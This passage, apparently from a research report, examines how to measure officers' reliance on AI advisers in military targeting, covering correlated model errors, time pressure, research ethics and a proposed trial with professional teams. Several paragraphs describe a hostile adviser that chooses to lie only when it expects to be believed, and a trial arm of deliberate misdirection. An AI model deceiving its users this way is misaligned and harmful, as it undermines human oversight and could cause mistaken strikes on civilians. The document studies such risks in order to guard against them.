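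Testers who check the results after every trial and stop when the estimate looks good can get a misleading estimate. Li and colleagues' upper bound remains valid however often testers check. Their method can also correct for differences between tests and real use, but only if testers know what those differences are, and nobody knows what mix of situations the next nuclear crisis will bring. The method measures how often new failures occur, but not how bad they are.

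Comparing two groups takes even more people than checking a clean record. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% two-sided significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from one dangerous error per 1,000 people to two, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group. The nine Google DeepMind experiments on manipulation had 10,101 participants in total. If people work in teams of five and answers within a team are slightly correlated (0.05), researchers would need about 28,200 people per group.

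### When everyone has the same adviser

These calculations assume independent trials, but thousands of officers might consult the same model. Suppose 100 headquarters each use a separate adviser that is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. On each occasion, an average of one headquarters gets wrong advice, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If they all share one adviser that is also wrong 1% of the time, the average is still one, but all 100 get wrong advice on 1% of occasions.

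People's caution only partly solves this. At the civilians' following rate, about 18 of the 100 headquarters would act on a mistake by the shared adviser. The chance that five or more act on wrong advice at the same time is about 1%, compared with less than one in 700,000 for separate advisers. This matters most when headquarters check alarms with each other, because a commander who doubts an alarm may call a colleague who may be reading the same false alarm from the same model.

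An individual headquarters may have no reason to avoid the danger. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off, because its failures coincide.

Buying AI advisers from different companies prevents fewer shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items,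 when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Forecasting is closer to what an intelligence analyst does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o and older Claude and Gemini models to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula used earlier for players who share a room, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

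Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Forecasts by a community of skilled forecasters showed no detectable shift toward the models' forecasts. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, whereas duty officers with less information might do so.

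Shared advisers also limit what experiments can show. If 500 officers all see the same ten planted errors, researchers learn a lot about the officers but have tested only ten errors. The 3 ÷ *n* rule would then greatly overstate how much they know about an eleventh error.

### How real conditions could change the result

People might check more carefully when lives are at stake, or they might be more afraid to overrule the AI. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) reports a small experiment in which 52 people diagnosed imaginary creatures from pictures, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. Some heard that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus, while others heard that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50. The second group took longer with the AI's advice but accepted more of its mistakes, the opposite of what Johnson had predicted.

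*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found a more encouraging effect. With money at stake, people asked for AI advice less often and, when advice was available, answered more accurately. Both results may hold, because people could ask for advice less often and still find it hard to overrule once they have seen it. A targeting system is closer to Johnson's experiment, because it shows officers its recommendation whether or not they ask. But having a few pounds at stake is very different from making a decision about war, so even the direction of the effect remains uncertain.

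The evidence on time pressure is better, though it comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. They had limited time for half the images. In about 7% of the assessments with AI, wrong advice overturned a right answer. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. A trial that only counted mistakes would have missed this difference. A related paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports average reliance on the advice of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed, with some finding that people relied less on automation when time was short.

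More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, in line with the results for radiologists and cadets. None of these studies randomly assigned experience or training, so the size of any protective effect is unknown. Training could also increase the danger if it teaches people to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could do the same, because an army could order its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The trucks would still be hit, even though an officer who obeyed that order would not be showing automation bias.

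Teams could catch more of an adviser's mistakes than officers working alone, or they could catch fewer. No experiment with professionals has shown which, and Kahn and colleagues call for laboratory experiments with teams. Repeated use could also make officers better or worse at catching mistakes. They might learn where a system tends to fail, but only if they find out when it was wrong. If they mostly see it being right, they will probably check it less, as the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests. More use also means more decisions, so the expected number of disasters can rise even if each decision becomes safer.

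A hostile adviser that adapts to people would almost certainly make things worse. The simple formula multiplies the average chance of wrong advice by the average chance of following it, but a hostile adviser could choose to lie only when it expects people to believe it. If officers follow 8.3% of wrong advice on average but 60% when they are tired and have no other data, ten lies told at those times would produce an average of six mistakes instead of 0.83. The trivia experiment by Musaffar and colleagues showed that an AI can time its lies this way, but it tested only students, over 25 rounds. No study has tested such an adviser on professionals over months.

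### Research without real harm

Giving officers wrong advice about real targets would be indefensible, even though it could answer many of these questions. Akbulut and colleagues state that it is wrong to cause real harm in experiments on people, citing the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of research ethics. The truck drivers would be most at risk in a targeting experiment, and they could not consent or leave the study.

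Researchers therefore use small or apparent harms. In the DeepMind experiments, participants appeared to risk no more than a bonus, and a committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the research. Participants then received an explanation by video and text and had to pass a quiz on it. Johnson told participants that their bonuses were at risk but paid everyone in full, then asked them to confirm their consent. Akbulut and colleagues also argue that small effects on individuals can indicate a risk of large harm to society. That argument applies better to advice given to millions of consumers than to a single decision to launch missiles.

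Researchers can plant more serious errors in the advice when they use simulated crises or old cases with known outcomes. In real operations, an army could run a new system without showing officers its recommendations, then compare those recommendations with what the officers did. This would show where the system and the officers disagree without putting anyone at additional risk, but not whether the officers would have followed the advice. An army could also randomly choose which officers see the advice, as the Wisconsin court did with its judges, provided that nobody knew which group would do better, every existing safeguard stayed in place, and no errors were planted in the advice.

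### A trial with professional teams

A feasible trial would recruit 128 teams of three serving officers at several staff colleges. Each team would work a two-hour simulated shift and decide whether to strike the vehicles in 24 reports. Half the vehicles would be military and half civilian. Four of the civilian reports, all in the second half of the shift, would be test reports on which the advice would differ between groups.

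| Type of advice | Four test reports | Other 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Sound | Correct | Correct |
| Accidental error | Wrong, because a database is out of date | Correct |
| Deliberate misdirection | Wrong, with selected evidence and persuasive answers to questions | Correct |

The researchers would randomly assign 32 teams to each type of advice, and then half of those teams to independent review. Under review, a fourth officer would see the underlying data but not the advice or the team's decision, and a strike would go ahead only if both the team and the reviewer approved it. Teams would know from the start whether they had a reviewer, because knowing this might make them less careful. The trial would need 448 officers, including the 64 reviewers, which is fewer than the 580 players in the nuclear hacking game by Schneider and colleagues.

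Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would publish their main outcome, which is the share of test reports on which a team approves a strike before any review. The main comparison would be between the accidental-error group and the no-advice group. If teams without advice wrongly approve 10% of these strikes, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, even if each team's four decisions are slightly correlated (0.1). If review cuts mistaken strikes from 25% to 10% across the two groups given wrong advice, the trial would have a similar chance of detecting it.

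The researchers would also count the military vehicles that each team lets escape. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. They would use the teams with sound advice to measure how much the system helps when it works, and compare accidental error with misdirection to measure how much harm persuasion adds. The wrong advice falls on the same four reports in both groups, so the hostile adviser can't choose when to lie. The trial would therefore probably understate the harm a real hostile adviser could do.

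An ethics committee would have to approve the trial, and the officers would agree in advance to an exercise in which some information might be wrong. That warning could make them more suspicious than they would be at work, but every group would get the same warning. Officers are used to following orders, so they would need a real chance to refuse, and their commanders should not see individual results. Afterwards, the researchers would show every team which advice was wrong.

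The results would give two of the numbers in the formula, how often professional teams follow wrong advice and how often a later check fails to stop them. The chance that the advice is wrong would have to come from the system's record in the field. The 16 reviewed teams with accidental errors would make 64 decisions on test reports. Even if none led to a strike, the upper bound on the chance that wrong advice leads to one would be about 5%. If the advice is wrong 1% of the time, mistaken strikes could then happen up to about once in every 2,000 decisions.
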